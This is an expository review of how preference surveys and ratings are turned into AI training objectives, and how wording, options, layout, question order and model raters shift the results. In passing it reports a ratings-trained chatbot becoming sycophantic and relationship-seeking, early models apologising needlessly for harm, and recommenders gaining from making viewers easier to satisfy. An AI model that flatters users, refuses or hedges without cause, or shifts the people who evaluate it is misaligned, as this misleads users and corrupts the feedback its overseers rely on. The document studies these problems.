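# Stability of survey-based preference measurements used to specify a learned objective

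## How survey answers become an objective

Many AI systems get their aims from people's answers to questions. Chatbot companies pay raters to choose between two replies, and video platforms ask viewers how satisfied they are. Researchers have asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in a fatal accident, and developers have asked what rules a chatbot should follow. Each produces a *surveyed target*, an objective for a learning system that consists of people's answers or comes from a statistical estimate based on them.

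Survey researchers have long known that answers depend on *survey conditions*, meaning everything about how someone asks a question except its subject: wording, answer options, question order, date, interviewer and sample. If the answers change with these conditions, the objective based on them may change too, and the system will then pursue something different.

A dispute over self-driving cars shows how large the difference can be. The Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, showed people pairs of unavoidable accidents and asked which one the car should choose. Its results suggested that the public wanted cars to favour some lives over others, such as women over men and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced much of this. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in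 the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two versions of the survey. In one version, people had to choose which group the car should save and which it should kill, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other version added the option to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it.

A carmaker that used the forced-choice answers would build a car that looks for women in order to spare them, whereas one that used answers to the other version would build a car that ignores gender. Because respondents were randomly assigned to a version, a difference between the two groups can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

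Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, defended the Moral Machine, which they had run. They pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. They also reported data from 585,531 users who set a slider for each moral dimension and could leave it in the middle. The most common position was indeed equality for gender, but not for age, where the sliders leaned clearly towards saving the young. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents, by contrast, wanted equal treatment on age. The sliders started from an estimate based on each user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues left open whether the methods measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or bring out different parts of preferences that people have not yet settled.

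### From question to score

Survey answers shape a system's behaviour in five steps. First, someone writes a question and decides who will see it. Second, people answer within the options offered. Third, a statistical model turns the answers into numbers and extends them to cases the survey didn't ask about. Fourth, those numbers become the objective. Fifth, an optimisation procedure searches for behaviour that scores well.

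Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, went from survey answers to an optimised system twice, using a different question format each time. They took about 5,200 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot and had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, write five responses to each. One format asked for a rating of a single response from 1 to 7, and the other asked which of two responses was better. They fitted a *reward model* to each set of answers. A reward model predicts people's judgements, and its score serves as the objective for another system. The answers used for fitting came from GPT-3.5-Turbo in place of human raters, because human answers cost too much at that scale. They then optimised using *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the language model and returns the one with the highest score.

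People also answered both questions. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the order implied by their ratings disagreed with their direct choice. That figure includes pairs that people rated equally but chose between when asked directly, so it overstates how often they reversed their preference. Even so, the two questions produce different training data about the same responses.

For pairwise choices the usual statistical step is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option one score, $s$, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes how often people choose one over the other:

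$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = s_A - s_B$$

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference of their scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For language models, a neural network computes the score from the text, so it can also score replies that no rater has seen.

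Bigman and Gray fitted no such model, but their percentages can illustrate one. In the forced choice 87.7% saved women, so the odds are 0.877/0.123, or about 7.1 to 1, and the score for saving women exceeds the score for saving men by $\log 7.1 \approx 1.96$. When "treat equally" is offered as a third option, the result depends on how the analyst handles that answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe a standard way, which is to count it as half a vote for each side. Women could then get at most 51.05% of the votes, and the gap between the scores shrinks to 0.04 or less. Bansal and colleagues instead drop "equal" answers before fitting, because the pairwise formula can't be fitted to them. Here, the scores for the whole sample would then depend only on the 2.1% who picked a side, about 26 people.

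The formula has no term for the wording of the questions, the options offered or the date of the survey. The scores therefore include any effect these had on the answers, as well as what people actually wanted.

### Four uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most familiar way of turning survey answers into an objective. Raters compare replies from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that raters often answer on a five- or eight-step scale running from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, which developers then typically reduce to a binary signal. He also notes that hardly anyone has studied how small changes to the rating screen affect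 the answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a form of survey research and find that it falls well short of that field's standards, for instance in defining which population the raters are meant to represent. Developers now also train on tasks that can be checked automatically and on feedback from other models, though human preferences still matter for safety training and evaluation.

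Moral-dilemma surveys estimate how much weight people give to features such as age or the number of lives at stake, so that a machine could apply the same weights. The Moral Machine did this for self-driving cars, and other researchers have asked people which of two patients should receive a donated kidney.

Recommender systems record every user's clicks and viewing time, but these do not show whether the user was glad to have watched. Some platforms, such as the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, therefore survey a fraction of their users about their satisfaction. A model can then predict how the other users would have answered, and the platform can include that prediction in the score it uses to rank the videos it shows next.

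In public consultations, developers ask people outside the company how a model should behave. They usually turn the answers into a written document and use it to specify the objective. The two best-known consultations handled this step quite differently.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to survey about 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The organisers had started the list with 21 examples and admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because participants in pilot runs without these steps often submitted off-topic statements. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers kept those that enough people in each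 of two opinion groups supported, removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and rewrote the rest from "The AI should not do X" to "Choose the response that is more X", the form their training method needs. During training, a grader model applied the resulting list of principles, called a constitution, to pairs of responses and picked the better one.

Anthropic used the public's votes to train a model and compared it with a matching model trained on the company's own constitution. The publicly trained model was less biased on a test covering nine social dimensions, and there was no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the two. Anthropic acknowledged that getting from the votes to a trained model involved judgement calls. For example, removing duplicate proposals discards the information that many people had independently proposed the same rule, and the researchers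 said they were not sure they had made the right trade-off.

OpenAI used its consultation to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions differ. They ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time on average. Where the rankings differed, a researcher or an automated procedure drafted changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

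These answers served as advice on the text of the Model Spec, which then shapes training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants. It also acknowledged that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback, and that people had judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

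### What an answer depends on

An answer has more inputs than the opinion behind it. Write it as

$$a = f(i, q, c, t)$$

where $i$ is the person, $q$ the subject of the question, $c$ the survey conditions and $t$ the time. (The date is strictly one of the survey conditions, but it deserves a letter of its own, since over time people change their minds as well as their answers.) A surveyed target is some summary of $a$ over many people and questions, such as a set of Bradley–Terry scores. Three different things can then count as stability.

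*Stability across survey conditions* means that the answer stays the same when only $c$ changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were able to test this unusually well because they decided what their subjects should value. They taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then showed them pairs of short routes and asked "Which shows better behavior?" Only the display differed between groups. One group saw the points each route had earned, another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither figure. Nobody told the subjects to use the figures, yet choices in both groups that saw a figure moved significantly towards the one displayed.

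*Stability across time* means that the same person gives the same answer to the same question on another day. Researchers usually measure it with *test–retest reliability*, the correlation between a group's answers to the same question asked twice, some time apart. A low correlation can mean that people answered carelessly, had no view, or changed their minds for good reasons. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the answers measure the right thing. For example, a rater who always picks the reply on the left will give identical answers on a retest that keeps the replies in the same positions.

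*Stability under influence* means that the target stays the same no matter what the system trained on it does. That system may be able to affect every input to $f$: who gets the questionnaire, what it covers, how the options look, and when it arrives. It may also change what respondents think by the time they answer, which changes $f$ itself. Good results on wording and retests don't establish this kind of stability, because researchers normally obtain them in settings where no optimiser is influencing the answers.

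Survey answers can be unstable because respondents have no opinion or form one only as they answer. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers correlated only weakly with the answers they gave later. He attributed this to *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion on the matter but reply to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1995 that people often have relevant concerns but no ready-made ranking, so while answering they build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a *constructed preference* can differ between "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the two phrases describe the same odds.

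Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see what opinion could explain those scores, and the researchers classed the case as a non-attitude, one of 25 among the 44. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone might reasonably see that reply as balanced or as evasive, so the researchers classed this case as a constructed preference, along with 13 others. The classification rests on their reading of the content,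 and since all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings generally.

Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within a rater call for different remedies, but a single round of pairwise choices can't separate them. Suppose 75% of choices favour reply A over reply B. Three quarters of the raters might firmly prefer A and the rest B. Every rater might instead prefer A in three contexts out of four. Or half the raters could always prefer A while the other half have no view and pick at random. Bradley–Terry assigns the same gap of 1.10 in all three cases. In the first case, the raters disagree, and someone has to decide whose view prevails. In the second, the answer depends on which contexts the survey sampled. In the third, half the data carry no information about what anyone wants. Asking the same people again under varied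 conditions would help to tell these cases apart, but most preference datasets contain few repeats.

### What optimisation adds

Opinion polls have all of these weaknesses, and people still find them useful. A reader who sees a result of 51% to 49% learns that the public is split, and can check the wording before drawing conclusions. But under Bradley–Terry the same result becomes a score gap of 0.04, and a system that always takes the higher-scoring option will choose the 51% side every time.

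Searching over many candidates makes this worse. Suppose the rating question happens to slightly favour replies with bullet points, half of a model's candidate replies contain them, and the candidates are otherwise equally good. Best-of-n then returns a bulleted reply with probability $1 - (1/2)^n$, which is 94% for four candidates and more than 99.9% for sixteen. Real candidates differ in other ways as well, so the effect would normally be weaker, but it still grows with the amount of search. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that optimising harder against non-attitudes and framing effects (changes in answers caused by describing the same matter differently) gives a model "fit more tightly to our measurement error". They also say that nobody yet knows how much this damages deployed models.

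Anthropic ran into a mild version of the problem during its public-input project, although the cause was the mix of training data, not the public's answers. Early versions of the models responded to the prompt "hey" by apologising for previous responses that were "inappropriate and harmful". The data contained too many comparisons about harmlessness, so the model that scored the replies rewarded harmless ones far more than helpful ones. The researchers noticed because the behaviour was absurd, and they reduced the weight on the harmlessness data. A bias caused by the wording of a survey question might be harder to notice.

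Optimising for survey answers also creates an incentive to shift them, which publishing a poll does not. A recommender trained on predicted satisfaction gets a higher score if viewers become easier to satisfy, or if the questionnaire mostly reaches those who are already easy to satisfy, and training can favour either result without anyone intending it.

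## Wording, answer options and format

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, following Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski's *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). A respondent works out what the question means, recalls whatever seems relevant, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to the available answers. Wording and layout can change the result at every step.

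When raters choose the more helpful of two chatbot replies, one may take "helpful" to mean accurate and another may take it to mean friendly, so they are answering different questions. If the instructions warn about made-up facts, raters will think of errors more readily than tone. Differences in length are easy to notice when the replies appear side by side, whereas a rater who sees one reply at a time has to compare it with some idea of an ordinary reply. Without a tie option, a rater who finds the two equally good has to pick one. Many people also save effort by settling for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing.

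Even very plain words can affect how people understand a question. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite a well-known example: people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although a yes to one amounts to a no to the other. "Forbid" probably sounds harsher than "not allow".

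### A choice that reverses

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. The first would result in 400 deaths, while the second had a one-in-three chance of no deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

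Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect by arguing that the wording sets a starting point from which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. The psychologist David Mandel later objected that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would mean the descriptions differ in content as well as wording.

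A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first group's choices would put the certain programme ahead by $\log(0.72/0.28) \approx 0.94$. Fitted to the second group's choices, it would put the same programme behind by 1.27. Pooling the two groups gives a gap of about −0.13, close to indifference, although each group clearly preferred one programme.

### What the options let people say

The Moral Machine, a survey on self-driving cars, collected nearly 40 million decisions about accidents that varied nine features, including age, gender and the number of people. The researchers estimated how much each feature raised the chance that users would spare a character. Users who thought gender irrelevant couldn't say so in the main game and could only choose on other grounds.

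When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, only 2.1% of people still chose to favour men or women. If the people given that option were similar to those forced to choose, at least 85% of the forced-choice group saved women but would have chosen equal treatment had it been available. Their answers show how they break a tie, which is a much weaker preference than wanting self-driving cars to favour women.

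Adding "treat them equally" as a third option changes what the survey measures. The forced choice concerns the outcome of one accident, in which the car arguably has only two courses open to it. The third option concerns the rule a car should follow, and an engineer can implement equal treatment by giving the car no information about gender. A developer has to decide which of these the survey is meant to measure before writing the options.

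Ties cause similar trouble in ratings of chatbot replies. Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings disagreed with their direct choices in 59% of comparisons. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but it swaps the figures for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.) Most of this disagreement involved ties, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45% of comparisons. Ties occur easily on a seven-point scale when about 80% of replies score above 4. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of comparisons, but that is about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

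Some of this disagreement would have appeared without any change of format, because people also disagree with one another. When the researchers compared one person's pairwise choice with the majority choice of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, is about 63%. The comparison is rough, but it makes the headline figure of 60% disagreement weak evidence about the effect of format.

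The explanations people gave are more informative. In one case, people who compared two replies directly preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated each reply separately marked the dense one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

Format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues tested their ratings-based and choice-based systems, each picking from 64 candidate replies, against an older OpenAI model on 553 new instructions. When people chose between replies, the untrained model won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-based system 39.2% and the choice-based system 45.1%. The choice-based system's clear lead disappeared when people rated the replies one at a time. The ratings-based system then gained 5 points over the untrained model and the choice-based system 4.3, a difference too small to be meaningful in a test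 of this size. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise choices before training, which suggests that it came from the answers and not from the training formula. A developer who tests a system with the question format used to train it may well get a better result than another format would give.

### Screen layout

Layout affects answers even when the wording and definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues paid 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts with the same definitions. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout. In one layout, people chose "hate speech", "offensive language", both or neither on a single screen. The other four put the two labels on separate screens, in varying orders.

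People using the single screen marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% in the other layouts. They also marked fewer as hate speech (26.8%, compared with 28.2% to 33.5%). The single screen takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use it.

They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classifying text, on the labels from each layout and compared the resulting classifiers on tweets held back from training. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

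| Offensive language | Agreement between labels | Agreement between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four separate-screen layouts | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Single screen against each of the others | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

The separate-screen models agreed with each other much more than their labels did, presumably because training averages out random differences between labellers. The single-screen model differed more from them, as one would expect if its layout had shifted most of the labels in the same direction, since averaging doesn't remove a consistent shift.

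Layout had a modest effect on accuracy. On test labels from all five layouts, the single-screen model reached a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language (the average of its accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets), while the other models reached 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, no layout differed from the rest in this way. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if the labels from each layout reflected a distinct and consistent idea of what counts as offensive.

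Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. Layout is a source of error if each tweet has a correct label. But if the labels from every layout are equally valid, a researcher who changes the layout also changes what the model learns, probably without meaning to. The second interpretation is hard to dismiss for offensive language, because nobody has an independent record of which tweets are offensive.

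### Priorities stated in advance

Instead of asking people to judge particular replies, developers can ask in general terms what they want from a chatbot, as public consultations often do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) collected both kinds of answer from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Before talking to any chatbot, participants used a slider to rate how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening reply had done on most of the same attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

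The two judgements people made after a conversation correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, but both correlated only weakly with the priorities the same people had stated beforehand. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models or the design of the task may be responsible, so the weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want. For example, someone can value creativity in general but not need it when asking about a tax form. The scores given after conversations were also bunched near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. Moreover, when people say they chose a response because it was well-written, that is also a survey answer, and they may be wrong about their own reasons.

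The ratings of the replies themselves allow a better test, because comparing replies to the same prompt holds the topic fixed and doesn't require anyone to explain a choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reanalyzes PRISM this way, looking at which of several replies people rated higher. It reports that ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points out of 100.

Optimising for in-conversation ratings has effects that few people would list as priorities. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the PRISM ratings and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later to compare it blind with a generic version. Participants preferred the model trained on the ratings. It was also more sycophantic, wrote longer replies and behaved more as though it wanted a relationship with the user. In the original survey, people had given factuality,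 fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89. They never had to trade accuracy against flattery, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer working from the stated priorities and one working from the ratings could end up with noticeably different chatbots.

### Fitting the respondents to the formula

Every method that learns from people's choices assumes some formula for how people choose. When the formula fits poorly, researchers normally improve it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people choose as the formula predicts, by deliberately producing format effects, which survey designers usually try to keep small.

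In their delivery game, a van loses a point for each move on ordinary road, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers modelled people's choices between routes with the Bradley–Terry formula, but considered different definitions of a route's score. *Partial return* is simply the number of points the van earned on the stretch shown. *Regret* is the number of points it gave up compared with the best possible play:

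$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{points earned} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V$ is the most the van can still earn from a given position. A route with less regret gets a higher score.

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination, so the most it can earn is $50 - 6 = 44$. Route A takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends seven moves from the destination. It has earned −2 and can still earn 43, so its regret is 3. Route B takes three moves towards the destination. It has earned −3 and can still earn 47, so its regret is 0. Route A therefore has the higher partial return, but route B has the lower regret. An algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return would treat a vote for B as evidence that the coin is worth less than it is, or that something along route B is worth more.

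Most work on learning from human feedback assumes that people's preferences follow partial return. Yet when participants were asked only which path they preferred, regret predicted their choices considerably better. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards either formula. The first was displaying the relevant figure beside each path. The second was teaching people to calculate the figure and having them practise choosing by it, with corrections, before the real choices began. The researchers repeated this experiment with a different game for the real choices, to see whether the training carried over. The third was rewording the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?". These were meant to encourage choices based on partial return and regret,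 respectively.

The table gives the share of choices that matched each formula, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that formula.

| Intervention | Matching partial return | Matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
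| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the figure or teaching them about it had large effects. Rewording the question moved people about ten points towards partial return but had no measurable effect for regret. The rewording result is based on nine people per group, after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for failing attention and comprehension checks. The significance tests treat the 400-odd choices in each group as separate observations, so they probably make the result look more certain than it is.

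Wording could also shift choices in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage choices that fit a third formula, based on how a route changed the van's expected total. It significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

Whether such interventions correct a measurement or create agreement with it depends partly on what the answers can be checked against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could test this in the game because they had set its scoring rules. They learned a reward from people's choices, had a simulated van optimise it, and measured how well the van drove by the true rules. In most of the comparisons, rewards learned from the steered groups produced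 near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group.

However, closer agreement with the formula and better driving did not always go together. Training people to use partial return raised agreement by 22 points, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which is that several quite different rewards can be consistent with the same choices. The question about decision-making left people's answers almost unchanged, but the driving still improved. Closer agreement cannot explain that improvement, which may have been chance because there were so few participants.

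The group trained on partial return also gives the clearest case of agreement produced by the survey's design. In the main task, these participants stopped reporting which path they preferred and instead reported which had "the highest score so far". During practice, the instructions had told them not to favour a van that merely looked likely to score well later. Asked afterwards how often they had agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale where 7 means always. The group trained on regret averaged 6.3. So participants in the partial-return group gave many answers that they would not have given if asked for their own preference.

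The answers can still be useful. "Which path has the highest score so far?" is a clear question, and a developer might want to know the answer. In the researchers' example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, whereas regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both are true, and a system could learn from both, but it would be wrong to treat the answers to either question alone as people's overall preference.

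Outside a game, nobody has the true scoring rules, so a poor fit between people's choices and the assumed formula is one of the few signs that the formula is wrong. Training respondents to follow the formula removes that sign. The case for this training is therefore convincing where someone can check the result independently, but much weaker for most of what developers want to learn from people. Chatbot training has mostly avoided the problem so far because raters usually judge single replies, for which the two formulas are largely the same. The problem matters more when people judge long conversations or tasks with many steps.

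### Language models as respondents

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which cost less and don't get tired. But question format also affects models' answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All of the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", even when that answer appeared in a random position. People tend instead to favour whichever answer comes first.

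Averaging over every possible order of the answers removed this effect, and the remaining responses were often split almost evenly between the options, especially in models without instruction training. This is misleading for researchers who use surveys to find out whose opinions a model represents, because the models seemed to resemble whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. Most of these models are now old, and some questions, such as whether the respondent has health insurance, have no true answer for a model. The study is therefore better evidence about this way of questioning models than about the opinions of current ones.

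A model can also simulate a particular person. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each of the 530 participants. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the competing chatbots in much the same order as the real ones. But an individual's own repeated answers predicted their judgements far better than the simulation did, and a chatbot's position on the screen influenced the simulated participants more than the real ones. Simulation might therefore be good enough for choosing between two chatbots, but not for learning what any one person wants.

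The most direct comparison with people uses Kern's 3,000 tweets. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label these tweets under twelve task designs, all with the same definitions. The models gave both labels at once in some designs and separately in others, saw either one tweet or six at a time, and had to state their confidence in half of the designs. When a model repeated the task under the same design, its labels agreed almost perfectly, with a median kappa of 0.91 (kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). Between designs, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

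A developer who tests a model rater only by rerunning the same prompt would miss how much the results depend on the choice of model and task design. The usual margin of error, which covers only sampling, leaves this out too. For offensive language, that margin would be plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, but it grew to 12.8 points when Reiter and colleagues included model choice and task design.

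For a fair comparison with people, the researchers left out the designs that asked for confidence, since Kern's labellers never had to state any. Among the remaining designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much between designs for models as between layouts for people, and the share labelled as hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the designs and layouts were not identical. They also don't measure the effect of wording, which the researchers kept fixed. The researchers did not train any classifiers on the labels.

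Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once led three models to find more hate speech and four to find less. Testing a questionnaire on people therefore can't show how a model will answer it, and testing it on one model may not show how another will.

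## Question order and adaptive questioning

People can answer a question differently depending on what they were asked just before it, even if its wording, options and layout stay the same. The earlier question brings certain facts, feelings or comparisons to mind, and people use them to answer the next one. Survey researchers call this change an *order effect*.

### Pulled closer or pushed apart

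Answering one question can shift the answer to the next in the same direction. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among people who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush. Bush was unpopular by then, and the question about him presumably led people to judge the country by his record.

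People may also want their answers to be consistent. Gallup found this when it asked about affirmative action for women and for racial minorities. Some respondents supported programmes for minorities because they had just supported them for women, or opposed programmes for women because they had just opposed them for minorities. Only white men's answers depended on the question order, so the order also changed the gap between white men and everyone else.

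Asking one question first can also widen the gap between its answers and those to the next question, which researchers call a contrast effect. In 1995, Gallup asked whether two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, were honest and trustworthy. Among people who said yes or no, 48% called Gingrich honest when asked about him first, but only 41% did when asked about Dole first. Dole's figure was 69% when he came first and 71% when he came second. The comparison with Dole seems to have lowered Gingrich's rating, but with about 400 people in each order, chance could explain either shift.

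*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) analyses the best-known case of question order moving answers closer together, a Gallup poll of 1,002 people in September 1997. Half the respondents said whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then answered the same question about Vice President Al Gore. The other half answered about Gore first. When the question about each man came first, 50% of respondents called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When it came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

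A developer who wants to know how much more people trust Gore than Clinton has to choose between the 18-point gap in the answers given first and the 3-point gap in the answers given second. The first answers may seem the natural ones to trust because they come before any comparison, though someone might reasonably want to judge the two men side by side, since they governed together.

Question order can matter even when the questions seem unrelated. In Gallup's daily poll, Americans rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The economist Angus Deaton reported in 2012 that people gave lower ratings if the interview had begun with political questions. The drop was much larger than the one during the worst of the financial crisis, and the political questions also affected other answers deep into the interview. A government that measured its success by this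 poll could therefore raise its score more by moving the political questions than by preventing a recession. Because rating one's whole life is difficult, people probably rely more on whatever is already on their minds.

### An equality between the two orders

Wang and Busemeyer found a regularity in the Clinton–Gore answers that isn't visible in the totals. The table groups people by their pair of answers, leaving out those who didn't say yes or no to both questions.

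| Is he honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Different answers (middle two rows)** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

Asking about Gore first moved about 7% of people from "no to both" to "yes to both", but it hardly changed how many gave different answers about the two men. In symbols, for any two yes–no questions A and B, the regularity is

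$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{AB}(\text{no, yes}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{BA}(\text{no, yes})$$

where the subscript gives the order of the questions.

Wang and Busemeyer derived this equality from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. The model represents a person's opinion as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow lies to a direction, the more likely that answer is. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, and the arrow starts from there for the next question. The equality holds whatever the angles are, so researchers can't adjust them to make the model fit the data.

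According to the model, a violation means that something other than answering the first question changed how people approached the second. A violation occurred in a 1999 Gallup poll that asked whether Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the baseball Hall of Fame. Many respondents knew little about them, so the interviewer described the gambling allegations against each player just before asking about him. When Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers about the two players, compared with 19% when Jackson came first. The model doesn't cover new information given between the questions, as the second description was.

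Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality much more widely in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys, 66 of them from the Pew Research Center, and two experiments of their own. Inside Science reported that the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back, but failed in a survey where other material came between them. The review *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) describes the equality as confirmed for perception and memory tasks as well as attitudes.

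"Held" here means that the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. With as many respondents as in the Clinton–Gore poll, a difference would need to be about 5.5 points to be significant, and in one of the small laboratory experiments a difference of 7.6 points was not significant. Any single survey is therefore a weak test, and the evidence comes mainly from the number of surveys.

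A much simpler account, in which a third of people repeat their first answer whatever their opinions, also predicts the equality for Clinton and Gore. Under this account, the share of people giving different answers to the two questions is two thirds of the share whose opinions of the two men differ, whichever question comes first. Applied to the answers people gave to whichever question came first, the account predicts that 61% would call Clinton honest when he came second and 69% would call Gore honest when he did. Among people who said yes or no to both questions, the actual figures were 59% and 67%, within sampling error of the predictions.

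Repeating an earlier answer can't explain every case, however. In a 1996 poll, Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. For each question, the share answering "many" or "almost all" was 10 to 12 points higher when that question came second. Repeating answers would only have moved the two shares towards each other. The equality still held to within 2 points.

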